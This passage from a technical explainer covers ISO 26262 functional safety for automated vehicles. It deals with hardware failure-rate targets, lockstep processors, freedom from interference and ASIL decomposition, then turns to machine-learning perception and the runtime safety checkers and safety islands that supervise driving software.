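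The 99% target is usually harder to meet than the hourly limit when the hardware totals less than 1,000 FIT. Above that, the hourly limit is stricter, and a 5,000 FIT computer would need more than 99.8% coverage to meet it. This matters for automated driving because, as Schildbach notes, its hardware is orders of magnitude more powerful than that of traditional control systems. Many of the standard's detailed analysis techniques become very burdensome or even impossible to apply.

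A million cars that each drive for one hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year. At the limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the fleet would have about 3.7 violations of a safety goal per year. The limit applies to each goal, so a fleet whose systems each had five ASIL D goals could have about 18 violations a year if no failure violated two goals at once. A million robotaxis that drove ten hours a day would have ten times as many. Not every violation ends in a crash, since the road may be empty when the steering fails.

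Schildbach considers the standard's target failure rates generally too high for the public to accept automated vehicles, but says that finished systems fail far less often than the targets allow. The first claim is hard to judge without knowing how many violations lead to injuries, and Schildbach gives no data for the second.

*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) works through a more realistic case, in which electric power steering must not turn the wheels unprompted. The chip that drives the steering motor has a failure rate of 28 FIT. A safety mechanism compares the measured motor current with the commanded current and opens a relay if the difference is implausible. It catches an estimated 90% of the chip's faults, so 2.8 FIT remain, and this one component uses more than a quarter of the ASIL D budget.

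The relay can also fail, so the system tests it at every start. In a full calculation with representative values, 99.98% of the risk from this part of the circuit came from faults that the current check missed, and 0.02% from pairs of faults.

That proportion would mislead a designer of driverless cars, where the main computer has a backup and most of the dangerous failures involve two faults. Suppose faults shut down each computer at a rate of 1,000 FIT, and nobody tests the backup. Over 9,500 hours, the average rate at which the main computer fails after the backup has failed is 4.75 FIT, nearly half the budget. If the car tests the backup before every one-hour trip, the rate falls to about 0.0005 FIT. These figures hold only if the two computers fail independently, which engineers have to demonstrate separately.

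All these results depend on estimates. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that component failure data vary widely and that analysts tend to treat correlated events as independent. It describes the calculation as a structured record of the analyst's best understanding, not a proof of safety. A result of 9.8 FIT is therefore weak evidence that a design is better than one with 10.2 FIT. The calculation is more useful for finding the few components that contribute most of the risk.

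### Lockstep, error correction and watchdogs

A processor can produce a wrong result without any sign of an error. To detect such errors, a lockstep processor runs the same program on two cores with the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs. According to Arteris' *Critical Safety Overview and Definitions*, the second core usually runs one or two clock cycles behind the first. Because of this delay, a brief disturbance in the power supply affects the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

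Comparing the cores' outputs takes very little time, which helps the system react within the fault-tolerant time. But if the outputs differ, the circuit cannot tell which core is right, so the processor normally has to stop or restart. Lockstep therefore makes a computer fail-silent, and the car needs another computer to continue driving. Becker and colleagues describe two common arrangements. One uses three computers, so that two can outvote a faulty third, and the other uses two computers that each shut down if they detect their own fault.

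Memory needs separate protection, because both cores may read the same corrupted value. An error-correcting code stores extra check bits with the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the circuit correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. If one bit of the requested deceleration flips, the processor still receives the right value, and if two flip, the circuit flags the value as unusable. The correction circuit can also fail unnoticed, which would be a latent fault, so designers usually have it tested when the car starts.

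A watchdog is a timer that the software has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a switch to the backup. A simple watchdog can miss a program stuck in a loop that contains the reset command. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, therefore describes stricter versions. One also treats a reset that comes too early as an error. Another checks that the program has run its steps in the right order and at the right times, which is typically necessary only for ASIL C and D.

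The watchdog's timeout must also fit within the time limit. In the BMW system, a watchdog that waited 500 milliseconds would be too slow for the switch to the fallback. If a safety mechanism catches a fault too late to prevent the hazard, the engineers have to count that fault as uncovered.

These mechanisms take up valuable chip area, so designers have to balance them against performance and power consumption from the start, according to the chip-technology supplier Arteris in Design & Reuse's *Navigating ISO 26262 Part 11*. Lockstep is especially demanding because it uses two cores to do the work of one. It also cannot detect a design error, since both cores execute the same faulty instruction and produce the same wrong answer.

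### Why software has no failure-rate target

Engineers can estimate how many random hardware faults a large fleet will suffer. A programming error is a systematic fault that causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. ZVEI says that software "does not fail with a certain probability". Under its rule, developers must take a measure against any software component failure that would violate a safety requirement, however unlikely the failure seems.

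ZVEI illustrates the rule with a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving. The software receives the speed from another ECU and allows the lock to engage only when that speed is zero. The developers ask what would happen if each component gave a wrong result. A false speed of zero could lock the steering on the motorway, so the software may accept a zero only after checking that the message is intact and in sequence. They develop this check to ASIL D and keep it simple. A false speed above zero in a parked car only leaves the steering unlocked, so it needs no safety measure.

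Because nobody can calculate a credible failure rate for new software, ISO 26262 prescribes how to develop it. Its tables list methods as recommended or highly recommended for each ASIL, and developers need a good justification for leaving out a highly recommended method.

**Design rules.** At ASIL D, the standard favours small components, simple interfaces and a restricted programming style. It discourages functions that call themselves and programs that request more memory while running, since either can exhaust the memory unpredictably. ZVEI recommends automatically checking code against a coding guideline whenever a programmer submits it. These rules were written for conventional programs and are hard to apply to neural networks.

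**Error handling.** *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the standard's table of error-handling methods. Graceful degradation, in which the software drops less important functions to preserve essential ones, is highly recommended for ASIL C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software performs the same task, is highly recommended only for ASIL D.

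Schildbach doubts that redundancy can reliably protect against software faults, because research has found that independent teams tend to make the same mistakes. Separately written programs are still better than identical copies, but engineers should not multiply their supposed failure rates as if the programs failed independently.

Test coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the software should brake if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle and the car is moving. Branch coverage, which the standard highly recommends from ASIL B upwards, needs only one test in which the car brakes and one in which it does not. If the radar reports the obstacle in the braking test, an error in the camera condition can go unnoticed.

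At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here: radar only, camera only, neither, and radar only with the car stationary. These tests reveal many more errors, but developers can't use coverage to detect a requirement they forgot to write down.

Some software has too many possible states for ordinary tests to cover. Schmid and colleagues used model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the system for states that violate a requirement. They applied it to BMW's switching software and found failures that they say other analyses would have missed. To keep the calculation manageable, they had to limit the combinations of failures and the depth of the search. The result applies only to the model, so developers still need evidence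 that the code matches it.

**Independent assessment.** Before release, an assessor judges whether all the evidence together shows that the product is safe enough. The required independence rises with the ASIL. At ASIL D, the assessor must come from outside the department that developed the product and be independent of it in management, resources and release authority. According to ZVEI, there is no established scheme for qualifying assessors, and carmakers do not expect assessment companies to be accredited. The industry relies on experience and reputation, which seems a weak basis for the last check on an ASIL D system.

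Schildbach describes one exception in which a failure rate does apply. A component may bypass the usual development process if its record in the field is good enough, which for ASIL D means an incident rate below 1 FIT, or one per billion hours. A million cars driving an hour a day would take about 2.7 years to accumulate one billion hours, and reasonable statistical confidence would require more. Any significant change to the software would weaken the case based on that record, so this route is unpromising for frequently updated driving software.

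### What an "ASIL D" chip or operating system covers

Most suppliers of chips and operating systems do not know which vehicles will use their products. ISO 26262 lets them develop a product as a "safety element out of context", based on assumptions about its future use. As ZVEI explains, the supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the product to meet them at a stated ASIL, and writes a safety manual that lists the conditions for its use.

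For example, a lockstep chip may signal a disagreement between its cores through an error pin. The chip's maker may assume in the manual that another component monitors the pin and switches off the steering motor within 10 milliseconds. If the circuit board's designer leaves the pin unconnected, the chip still detects the fault and behaves as specified, but the motor keeps turning, which violates the steering system's safety goal.

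The integrator, usually the carmaker or the supplier of the complete ECU, has to compare the assumptions with the actual vehicle. The main questions are:

- Do the assumed safety requirements match those of the vehicle, including its safe state? A chip that shuts down after every fault may not suit a driverless car.
- Do the chip's detection time and the rest of the reaction fit into the fault-tolerant time?
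- Does the vehicle provide the external parts that the manual assumes, such as a separate watchdog or voltage monitor?
- Do the temperatures and operating hours match those behind the failure-rate estimate?
- How much of the failure budget does the component use? Schildbach gives the example of an ECU rated at 3 FIT, which leaves less than 7 FIT for everything else that contributes to the same ASIL D goal.

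The failure rate in a supplier's documents may also depend on the customer's choices. Texas Instruments provides a calculation tool in which customers select the safety mechanisms they intend to use, and the selection changes the results. A customer who turns off a memory test to save time can no longer rely on a failure rate calculated with that test selected.

An operating system has no FIT rating because it is software. An ASIL D claim may cover how it schedules programs and separates their memory, provided the processor works correctly and the integrator has configured both functions as the manual requires. The claim does not raise the ASIL of the programs that run on the operating system, so an ordinary music player remains QM.

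ZVEI says that if an assumption does not hold, the component is unsuitable or the integrator has to add safety measures. It also warns that integrators can easily overlook the tests assigned to them in the manual. ISO 26262 allows functions the vehicle does not use to remain in the software if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive. Removing them, as aviation projects do, would give the customer a special version without the same record of use in other projects.

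## Splitting a requirement between parts that must fail independently

ASIL D development is expensive, so engineers try to confine it to as few parts of the vehicle as possible. Part 9 of ISO 26262 gives them two ways to do this. Under the coexistence rule, QM or lower-ASIL software may run beside ASIL D software if engineers show that it cannot interfere, so a music player can share a computer with braking software. Under ASIL decomposition, two redundant parts with lower ASILs, such as a main driving computer and its fallback, may together meet an ASIL D requirement if engineers show that the parts are independent.

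### Software of different levels on one computer

The coexistence rule requires developers either to build all the software on an ECU to the highest ASIL of any component on it or to ensure that lower-rated components cannot interfere with higher-rated ones, according to AUTOSAR (2024), an industry consortium that standardises software platforms for ECUs. Developers who want to build a component to a lower ASIL must therefore show that it cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones.

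The proof that one part cannot interfere with another has to cover timing, execution and exchange of information as well as memory. ISO 26262 groups its examples of interference under these headings. A music player could overwrite the braking software's data, use up its processor time, lock a resource it is waiting for, or pass it a corrupt value.

ZVEI calls the two strategies "maximum ASIL design" and "mixed ASIL design". In a maximum ASIL design, developers apply the most demanding process to every program and require the non-safety programs not to disturb the others. The programs need no partitions, so the processor loses no time switching between protected areas. But even an ASIL D process leaves some errors in the code, and nothing in this design stops them from spreading. Software from outside suppliers is also hard to include, because the integrator often does not know how it was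 developed.

In a mixed ASIL design, developers use ASIL D methods only for the safety-related programs and the mechanism that protects them. They can reuse existing QM software, and the partition may also stop errors in the safety-related programs from spreading. However, the design is more complicated and runs somewhat slower. Developers often have to restructure older code first, because its safety-related and other functions are tightly coupled. The newer Adaptive AUTOSAR platform adds further difficulties, and *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* describes problems from live projects that existing mechanisms do not solve.

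ZVEI associates the maximum design with ECUs whose software is mostly safety-related, and the mixed design with ECUs that have few safety functions or need third-party software. Separating the levels is almost unavoidable in a central computer that runs streaming apps, while a single level is probably simpler for a steering ECU that does almost nothing else.

Chip designers usually choose a single level as well, according to Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference*, because mixing levels within one chip's hardware is difficult. In the company's example, a video chip receives images from a front camera with an ASIL and a parking camera rated QM, and a fault in the parking channel could disturb the front channel. The most effective remedy is to separate the channels completely and give each its own clock, power supply and memory, but this is costly and usually feasible only in a new design.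 If the whole chip meets the ASIL, its built-in diagnostics can instead switch off a faulty parking channel. The receiving computer can also check the front camera's data and go to a safe state if they are corrupt. In a driverless car, this check prevents the computer from acting on a false image, but the car still loses its front camera.

### Harm from a program that has not failed

Freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures, which by definition begin with the failure of one element. In *A question about ISO26262*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Haworth (2017) pointed out a possible gap in this definition, since one element may cause another to fail while working correctly itself. For example, a navigation program might calculate a long route correctly but occupy the processor for so long that the braking software misses its deadline. Because the navigation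 program has not failed, this may not formally be a cascading failure.

Rae (2017) replied that the problem disappears if "failure" includes not meeting safety requirements. This reading works if there is a suitable requirement, such as a limit on the navigation program's processor time. But ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for QM functions, so the requirement is most likely to be missing where the partition depends on it.

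Thomas (2017) agreed with Rae but thought it generally impractical to assess everything each element might do. Engineers therefore need protection in the architecture, such as separate processors or a highly reliable scheduler. This is the most useful of the replies, because a scheduler that enforces a time limit stops the navigation program whether or not anyone calls its behaviour a failure.

While the second edition of ISO 26262 was still a draft, Ward (2017) mentioned proposals for more guidance on "dependent failure initiators", which Ward believed would cover elements that operate normally but still disturb others. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) added guidance on dependent failures, including an annex on identifying them. But the definition of a cascading failure in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) still starts with the failure of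 an element, so engineers who follow it literally could still overlook the navigation program.

Two other participants disagreed about how far to trust claims of non-interference. Pont (2017) was sceptical of claims that one program could not interfere with another on the same processor, and sometimes less sceptical of claims only to detect interference. Chapman (2017), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 55, Issue 12*, answered a similar doubt by citing a real project. Its developers had claimed that software at lower levels could not interfere with software at SIL 4, the highest of four safety integrity levels used in other industries, and the system went into service. Such an argument can evidently convince the people who approve a system, but their approval alone does not prove the argument correct.

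### What separation costs in a real drive controller

*Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (Denzinger, Becker and Ulbrich, 2026) examines the software of a controller for a car's motion and drive. Because the original data are confidential, the paper provides statistics and a tool called Driverator, which generates artificial software with similar properties.

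Of the controller's software components, 41% are QM, 7% ASIL A, 14% ASIL B, 10% ASIL C and 28% ASIL D. A maximum ASIL design would therefore raise 72% of the components to ASIL D. This is a share of components, not lines of code, so it is only a rough guide to the extra work.

Separating the levels also increases the number of tasks, the groups of functions that the operating system starts as a unit. The controller repeats most of its functions at fixed intervals, 31% of them every 5 milliseconds. One task per interval would be simplest, but the 5-millisecond functions range from QM to ASIL D, and Denzinger and colleagues require developers to keep the levels separate when they merge functions into tasks. The developers therefore need several tasks for the same interval.

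Each task needs services such as communication, which take processor time. In the case study, these services add 24–57% to the execution time of a task with one function, 19–48% with two functions, and 8–14% with six or more. For six functions that each need 100 microseconds every 5 milliseconds, the services would add 48–84 microseconds in one task, but 114–288 microseconds if the developers had to divide the functions into three tasks of two. The maximum overhead would rise from 1.7% to 5.8% of the processor core's time.

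Memory and timing also limit the choice of core. All functions of one component must run on the same core and fit into its memory, where the basic software alone takes up 634 to 1,258 kilobytes. A signal may pass through as many as 18 functions between a sensor and a motor, and the result must arrive before the data are too old. A developer who moves an ASIL D component to another core to separate it from QM software may find that the new core lacks memory or that the signal arrives too late.

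The study is better evidence of the overhead of separation than of its effectiveness. Its figures are cautious estimates from early in development, and the published characteristics correlate only moderately with the original data. Denzinger and colleagues also do not model interference, but assume that the configuration prevents it or that generous time estimates cover it. The QM components in the study belong to a drive controller, so a computer that also runs infotainment could have a very different mix of components.

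### Three ways to split an ASIL D requirement

Coexistence leaves the ASIL D software at ASIL D. Engineers need decomposition to lower the ASIL of a safety-related part itself. They replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign these to independent elements, each of which must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement, and they remain valid in the current edition. The examples below apply them to the requirement that a fault must never steer the car out of its lane.

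| Split | Example |
|---|---|
| C(D) + A(D) | The driving computer checks its own steering commands to ASIL C, and the steering ECU separately blocks dangerous commands to ASIL A |
| B(D) + B(D) | Two differently designed computers each check the steering command to ASIL B, and either can block it |
| D(D) + QM(D) | QM planning software proposes a steering angle, and a small ASIL D program blocks it if it is dangerous |

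Engineers may also choose higher levels than these. The splits are easier to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because each pair then adds up to 4. The sum is only a memory aid and does not mean that two ASIL B programs are as reliable as one ASIL D program.

Engineers may split a requirement more than once. An ASIL C(D) requirement can become B(D) and A(D), and with further splits, four ASIL A(D) elements could in theory meet an ASIL D requirement. Engineers would then have to show that all four are independent of one another, which means examining six pairs.

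When one element performs a function and the other monitors it, ISO recommends giving the monitor the higher level, since it is generally smaller and simpler. This makes D(D) + QM(D) attractive for automated driving, where planning software is very hard to develop to ASIL D. However, the monitor must then detect every dangerous command by itself. A fixed limit on the steering angle, for example, can stop a violent swerve but not a gentle drift into the next lane.

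### Duties that stay at ASIL D

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. "ASIL B(D)" means that developers build the element to ASIL B but use it to achieve an ASIL D goal. The bracket matters because several duties remain at the higher level:

- The hardware targets for random faults do not change, so the 10 FIT limit still applies.
- The reviews, audits and final safety assessment follow the ASIL of the safety goal, as do the tests that combine the two elements.
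- Engineers must provide evidence that the elements are sufficiently independent. If they cannot, both elements have to meet ASIL D.
- In general, engineers may not use decomposition to lower the ASIL of a part that selects between two channels or switches from one to the other.

Decomposition reduces the effort of preventing systematic faults in each element, but it does not permit less reliable hardware. Engineers are often unsure which ASIL applies to parts that both elements share. In a comment under Analog Devices' article, a reader describes a battery monitor with two ASIL C(D) measurements, one of voltage and one of temperature, that share a power regulator and other circuits. The reader asks whether ASIL C is enough for the shared circuits. Under Part 9, it is safest to assume that they need ASIL D unless the engineers can show that a fault in them cannot cause both measurements to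 fail.

Decomposition must also account for the difference between acting wrongly and not acting at all. If either of two computers can block a steering command, a wrong command is less likely to reach the wheels, but a false alarm in either computer can leave the car without steering. ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider each safety requirement individually. If switching off does not prevent the hazard, they must also show that the redundant elements are sufficiently available. A driverless car therefore needs one argument that its computers will not steer it wrongly and another that at least one of them will keep steering until the car has stopped.

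Some designs use the brakes as the backup for steering. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes, among its examples of dependent designs, a system that detects a steering control failure and uses the speed control to bring the car to a safe stop. This works only if the cause of the steering failure has not also disabled the brakes.

### Two driving computers with shared parts

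Engineers use a dependent failure analysis to look for connections that could make both parts fail. For example, a driverless car might have to keep steering until it has completed a safe stop. Its designers split this ASIL D requirement into B(D) for the main computer and B(D) for the fallback. The two computers sit in separate housings but share a power supply, a chip design and a software library for geometric calculations.

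To find shared causes of failure, the engineers list everything the two computers have in common, starting from the circuit diagrams, parts lists and software inventories. Besides the three known items, they may find that both computers use the same cooling circuit, cable duct or clock. They also look for ways one computer could disturb the other, such as a short circuit that lowers the shared supply voltage.

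**Trace the effects.** A fault tree shows which combinations of faults lead to a dangerous event. In this car, steering stops if both computers stop, and each computer stops if it fails itself or loses power:

(main fails or supply fails) and (fallback fails or supply fails)

This simplifies to:

supply fails, or (main fails and fallback fails)

The simplified formula shows that a supply failure alone is enough, although the original seems to require two failures. The simplification works only if the tree represents the supply failure in both branches as the same event. *ALFRED* (2021) presents a method for tracking such links and applies it to emergency braking with two ultrasonic sensors that share a battery.

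If both computers use the same chip design, any design defect is present in both and may appear under the same conditions. A shared software library could be worse, because both computers may call it with the same input. If the library mishandles the jump in heading from 359 to 0 degrees as the car turns through north, both computers would command the same violent correction at the same moment, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the fault.

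**Choose measures and verify them.** The engineers need a measure for each shared cause and evidence that it works.

| Shared part | Measure | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Two batteries with separate wiring and converters | Disconnect and short-circuit each supply in turn, and check that the other computer completes a safe stop |
| Chip design | A different chip in the fallback | Ask both suppliers whether the chips contain the same licensed circuit blocks |
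| Software library | A separately written library in the fallback, or one shared library developed to ASIL D | Compare the software inventories at every release, and test with critical inputs such as the turn through north |

Under ISO 26262, duplicating hardware or software generally does not justify a lower ASIL, because both copies contain the same systematic faults. The standard allows an exception if analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that the shared causes of failure lead to a safe state. Shutting down both computers might count as a safe state in a car with an attentive driver, but not in a driverless car at speed.

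Developing one shared version of the library to ASIL D is probably better than writing a second one. The library is small enough to test thoroughly, and Schildbach notes that separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. The coexistence rule then applies inside each computer, so the surrounding ASIL B(D) software must not be able to corrupt the library's data.

The engineers then have to repeat the analysis, because a measure can introduce a new shared part. If both batteries charge from one source, a voltage surge could damage both computers. An isolating switch can prevent this, but the switch is then safety-critical too.

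### What a small shared fraction does to the failure rate

By the definition that exida quotes from the 2011 edition, failures are dependent if engineers cannot find the probability of their joint occurrence by simply multiplying the individual probabilities. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that each computer fails once per million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same hour is:

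10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

Now assume that 1% of each computer's failures come from a shared cause that stops both. The rate of double failures from that cause is:

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten thousand times higher. The remaining 99% of failures coincide by chance at slightly under 10⁻¹² per hour, which is negligible in comparison.

| Shared fraction | Double failures per hour | Double failures a year in a million cars driving an hour a day |
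|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹² | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 37 |

If 1% of each computer's failures have a shared cause, double failures alone reach the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. Halving each computer's failure rate cuts coincidental double failures to a quarter, but it only halves those from shared causes. Reducing the shared fraction from 1% to 0.1% cuts total double failures by about 90% without making the computers more reliable.

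ISO 26262 requires a mainly qualitative analysis of dependent failures rather than an estimate of this fraction, because no general and sufficiently reliable method exists for quantifying them. Joint failures of well-designed systems are too rare to provide much data, and experience with one design may not apply to another. For a software defect, even the underlying failure rate is unknown. If the shared cause is a physical part, such as a voltage converter, engineers can estimate its failure rate, and its failures count towards the hardware target.

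The nuclear industry does attempt such estimates. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) divides a component's failure rate into an independent and a dependent part. It distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. In the driving computers, the cause is the library's defect, and the coupling factor is that both computers use the same library. One of the methods in the paper starts from system attributes that help prevent common-cause failures.

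Carmakers could use similar estimates to compare designs, for example to decide whether a second battery or a different chip would reduce the risk more. But the estimates would not prove that a car meets the 10 FIT limit, because they depend almost entirely on a fraction that nobody can measure before the cars are on the road.

Two computers that share no parts can still make the same mistake about the same scene. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that technical measures can often address the common causes of hardware and software faults, but cannot entirely address the common causes of limited performance. A camera and a radar work on different principles, so low sun that blinds the camera leaves the radar unaffected, but heavy rain can degrade both. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same images may miss the same pedestrian.

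## Perception, machine learning and planning on the safety-critical side

Le Lann puts the AI that interprets radar, lidar and camera data in a part of the vehicle that must comply with ASIL D. This separates the AI from the music player but does not make the AI's output correct. A pedestrian detector may still overlook a person in dark clothing even if it has its own computer, with a lockstep processor and memory protected by an error-correcting code. No component has failed in that case, so no safety mechanism reacts.

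If a detector misses one in 10,000 of the pedestrians in a car's path, and the car meets ten of them an hour, it misses one about every 1,000 hours. The ASIL D limit for random hardware failures is one violation of a safety goal per 100 million hours. The comparison is loose, because that limit does not cover errors made by a working network and not every missed pedestrian gets hurt. But the gap is wide enough to explain why carmakers try to make the car safe without relying on an ASIL D detector.

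### Software methods and trained networks

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed how much of Part 6, the software part of the 2011 edition, suits machine learning. Part 6 listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. Even assuming that developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code, about 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply at all.

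| Technique | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the limits of the input range | Applies | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Fault injection | Applies | Testers can cut connections in the network or change its weights, the numbers it learned in training |
| Walk-through of the code by reviewers | Needs adapting | Reviewers cannot read a network's logic from its weights |
| Ban on using one variable name for several purposes | Does not apply | A trained network has nothing that corresponds to this |

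Most of the highly recommended techniques that did apply to machine learning belonged to the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for the highest-risk functions. Test coverage also loses most of its value as a measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because a network typically runs the same instructions for every image. One photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of its code.

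A more basic problem is that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification against which developers can verify each step. Nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so a set of training images replaces the specification, and it always leaves cases out. Salay and colleagues suggested adding partial rules where possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall can filter out some false detections. They also warned that training on the same images can produce a different network each time, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

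They did not think machine learning needed a new kind of failure analysis, since a network fails like most other software, by giving a wrong output. They recommended that the standard describe each technique's purpose instead of its details, so that developers could find equivalents for networks.

### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO has dealt with these problems mainly in separate documents. The case of the overlooked pedestrian falls under ISO 21448. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also covers gaps in the specification. According to ISO, the draft second edition still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

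ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), combines the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI. If a flipped bit changes one of a pedestrian detector's weights, developers follow an adapted version of ISO 26262. If the detector works as designed but its training images included too few people at night, they follow an extended version of ISO 21448. The document also covers collecting and checking training data, and an annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

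ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to write an assurance argument for each project, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector, for example, because ISO considered detailed requirements impossible when the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the process for an object detector.

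ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers complete driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, from design to monitoring after release. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025. These probably include most of the driverless cars on the road in 2026.

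ISO is revising all three documents. ISO reports that it registered a new edition of ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. In February 2026, ISO decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts of a full international standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) covers requirements for every type of AI. More specific parts, for instance on machine learning, are to follow.

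ISO's planned technical report *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) may be more useful in practice, because carmakers currently have to justify their own limits for errors such as missed pedestrians. Work on the report began only in June 2026.

### A planner, a checker and a safe stop

The usual design for a learned planner is the D(D) + QM(D) split, in which a small ASIL D program checks what the planner proposes. Salay and colleagues described the same idea as a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours that the learned component may choose from.

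*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition of safety that a checker can calculate. The car is safe if the distance it can travel without hitting anything is greater than the distance it needs to stop, both ahead and to the side. The definition treats lane boundaries as obstacles, so leaving the lane is also unsafe.

The checker uses this calculation in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

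1. Perception reports the objects and free space around the car.
2. The planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each point on it.
3. The checker calculates whether the car could follow the trajectory until the next check and then still stop in the free space.
4. If so, the trajectory goes to the steering and brakes. If not, the checker rejects it, and a fallback that does not need the planner carries out a safe stop.

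Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), and a lorry has broken down in its lane 120 metres ahead. A defect in the planner makes it propose to continue at the same speed. The checker assumes that the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is:

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

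The checker runs every 0.1 seconds. The car covers another 3 metres in that time, so the checker requires more than 93 metres of free road. When the lorry is 120 metres away, the checker accepts the trajectory. After 0.9 seconds, the lorry is 93 metres away and the checker rejects the next trajectory. The fallback brakes, and the car stops 3 metres from the lorry.

A real design would need a larger margin, but the calculation takes only a few lines of code, which developers can realistically write and test to ASIL D without understanding why the planner was wrong.

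The result depends entirely on the calculation's inputs. The table shows what happens to the same car if one input is wrong.

| Error | Distance to the lorry when the checker rejects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 m | Stops 3 m from the lorry |
| Perception places the lorry 15 m too far away | 78 m | Hits it at 43 km/h |
| Perception misses the lorry until it is 60 m away | 60 m | Hits it at 68 km/h |
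| The road is wet and the car slows by only 4 m/s every second | 93 m | Hits it at 60 km/h |

The checker calculates correctly in all four cases, but if it takes its object list from the same perception software as the planner, it approves every trajectory towards a lorry missing from that list.

Jha and colleagues describe a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot that followed this pattern. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, and Autopilot accelerated towards another vehicle it had not yet detected. A checker with the same information would have found the road clear and allowed the acceleration.

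The checker therefore needs its own source of information, such as a lidar or radar that detects anything solid in the path without having to recognise it. This causes more false alarms. A radar may register a bridge or a metal plate in the road as an obstacle, and the checker would then stop the car on a motorway with traffic close behind.

A checker placed too early in the chain can also miss faults. In another of their examples, a human driver cuts in front of the automated car at 33.5 metres per second, which reduces the automated car's safety margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. A checker that examined only the planner's trajectory would have missed this fault if it arose later, in the software that turns the trajectory into throttle and brake commands. Those commands need their own check, preferably in the ECUs that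 carry them out.

### The safety island

The chips that run large neural networks often lack the protection that a brake controller has. A safety island is a small, high-integrity processor on or beside such a chip that supervises it and can run safety-critical programs itself. In *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) mention an early form, the separate ASIL D microcontroller from Infineon in NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin platform.

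The proposed island would act as a watchdog, count memory errors and start self-tests on the large chip. It could have the chip run a calculation twice in different ways and compare the results. It could also limit each program's use of shared memory, or pause a program that slows the others. After an error, it could restart the affected component or switch the vehicle to a reduced mode.

If engineers build the island into the chip, it can monitor the internal connections and react almost immediately, but they have to adapt it to each new chip. They can reuse an island on a separate piece of silicon with standard connections, but it cannot monitor everything, and its slower reaction uses up more of the fault-tolerant time interval.

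A safety island can detect a frozen program, a late result, a memory error or a difference between two runs of the same calculation, but it cannot detect that a pedestrian is missing from an object list that arrives on time and undamaged. Running the perception network again on the same image does not help, because it misses the same pedestrian.

Abella and colleagues consider an ordinary microcontroller sufficient if it can respond to every error by bringing the system to a safe state in time. If the large chip has to keep working after a fault, it needs more support. In a driverless car, the island might have enough computing power to follow a prepared stopping path, but probably not to run the full perception software. A car that has to steer around obstacles before it stops therefore needs a second powerful computer. Their paper describes a concept with some features still to be developed,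 so it cannot show what share of errors an island would catch.

### Fault-injection experiments on driving software

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers introduce faults into a system and observe the effects. The experiments below used simulated traffic, although some ran real driving software.

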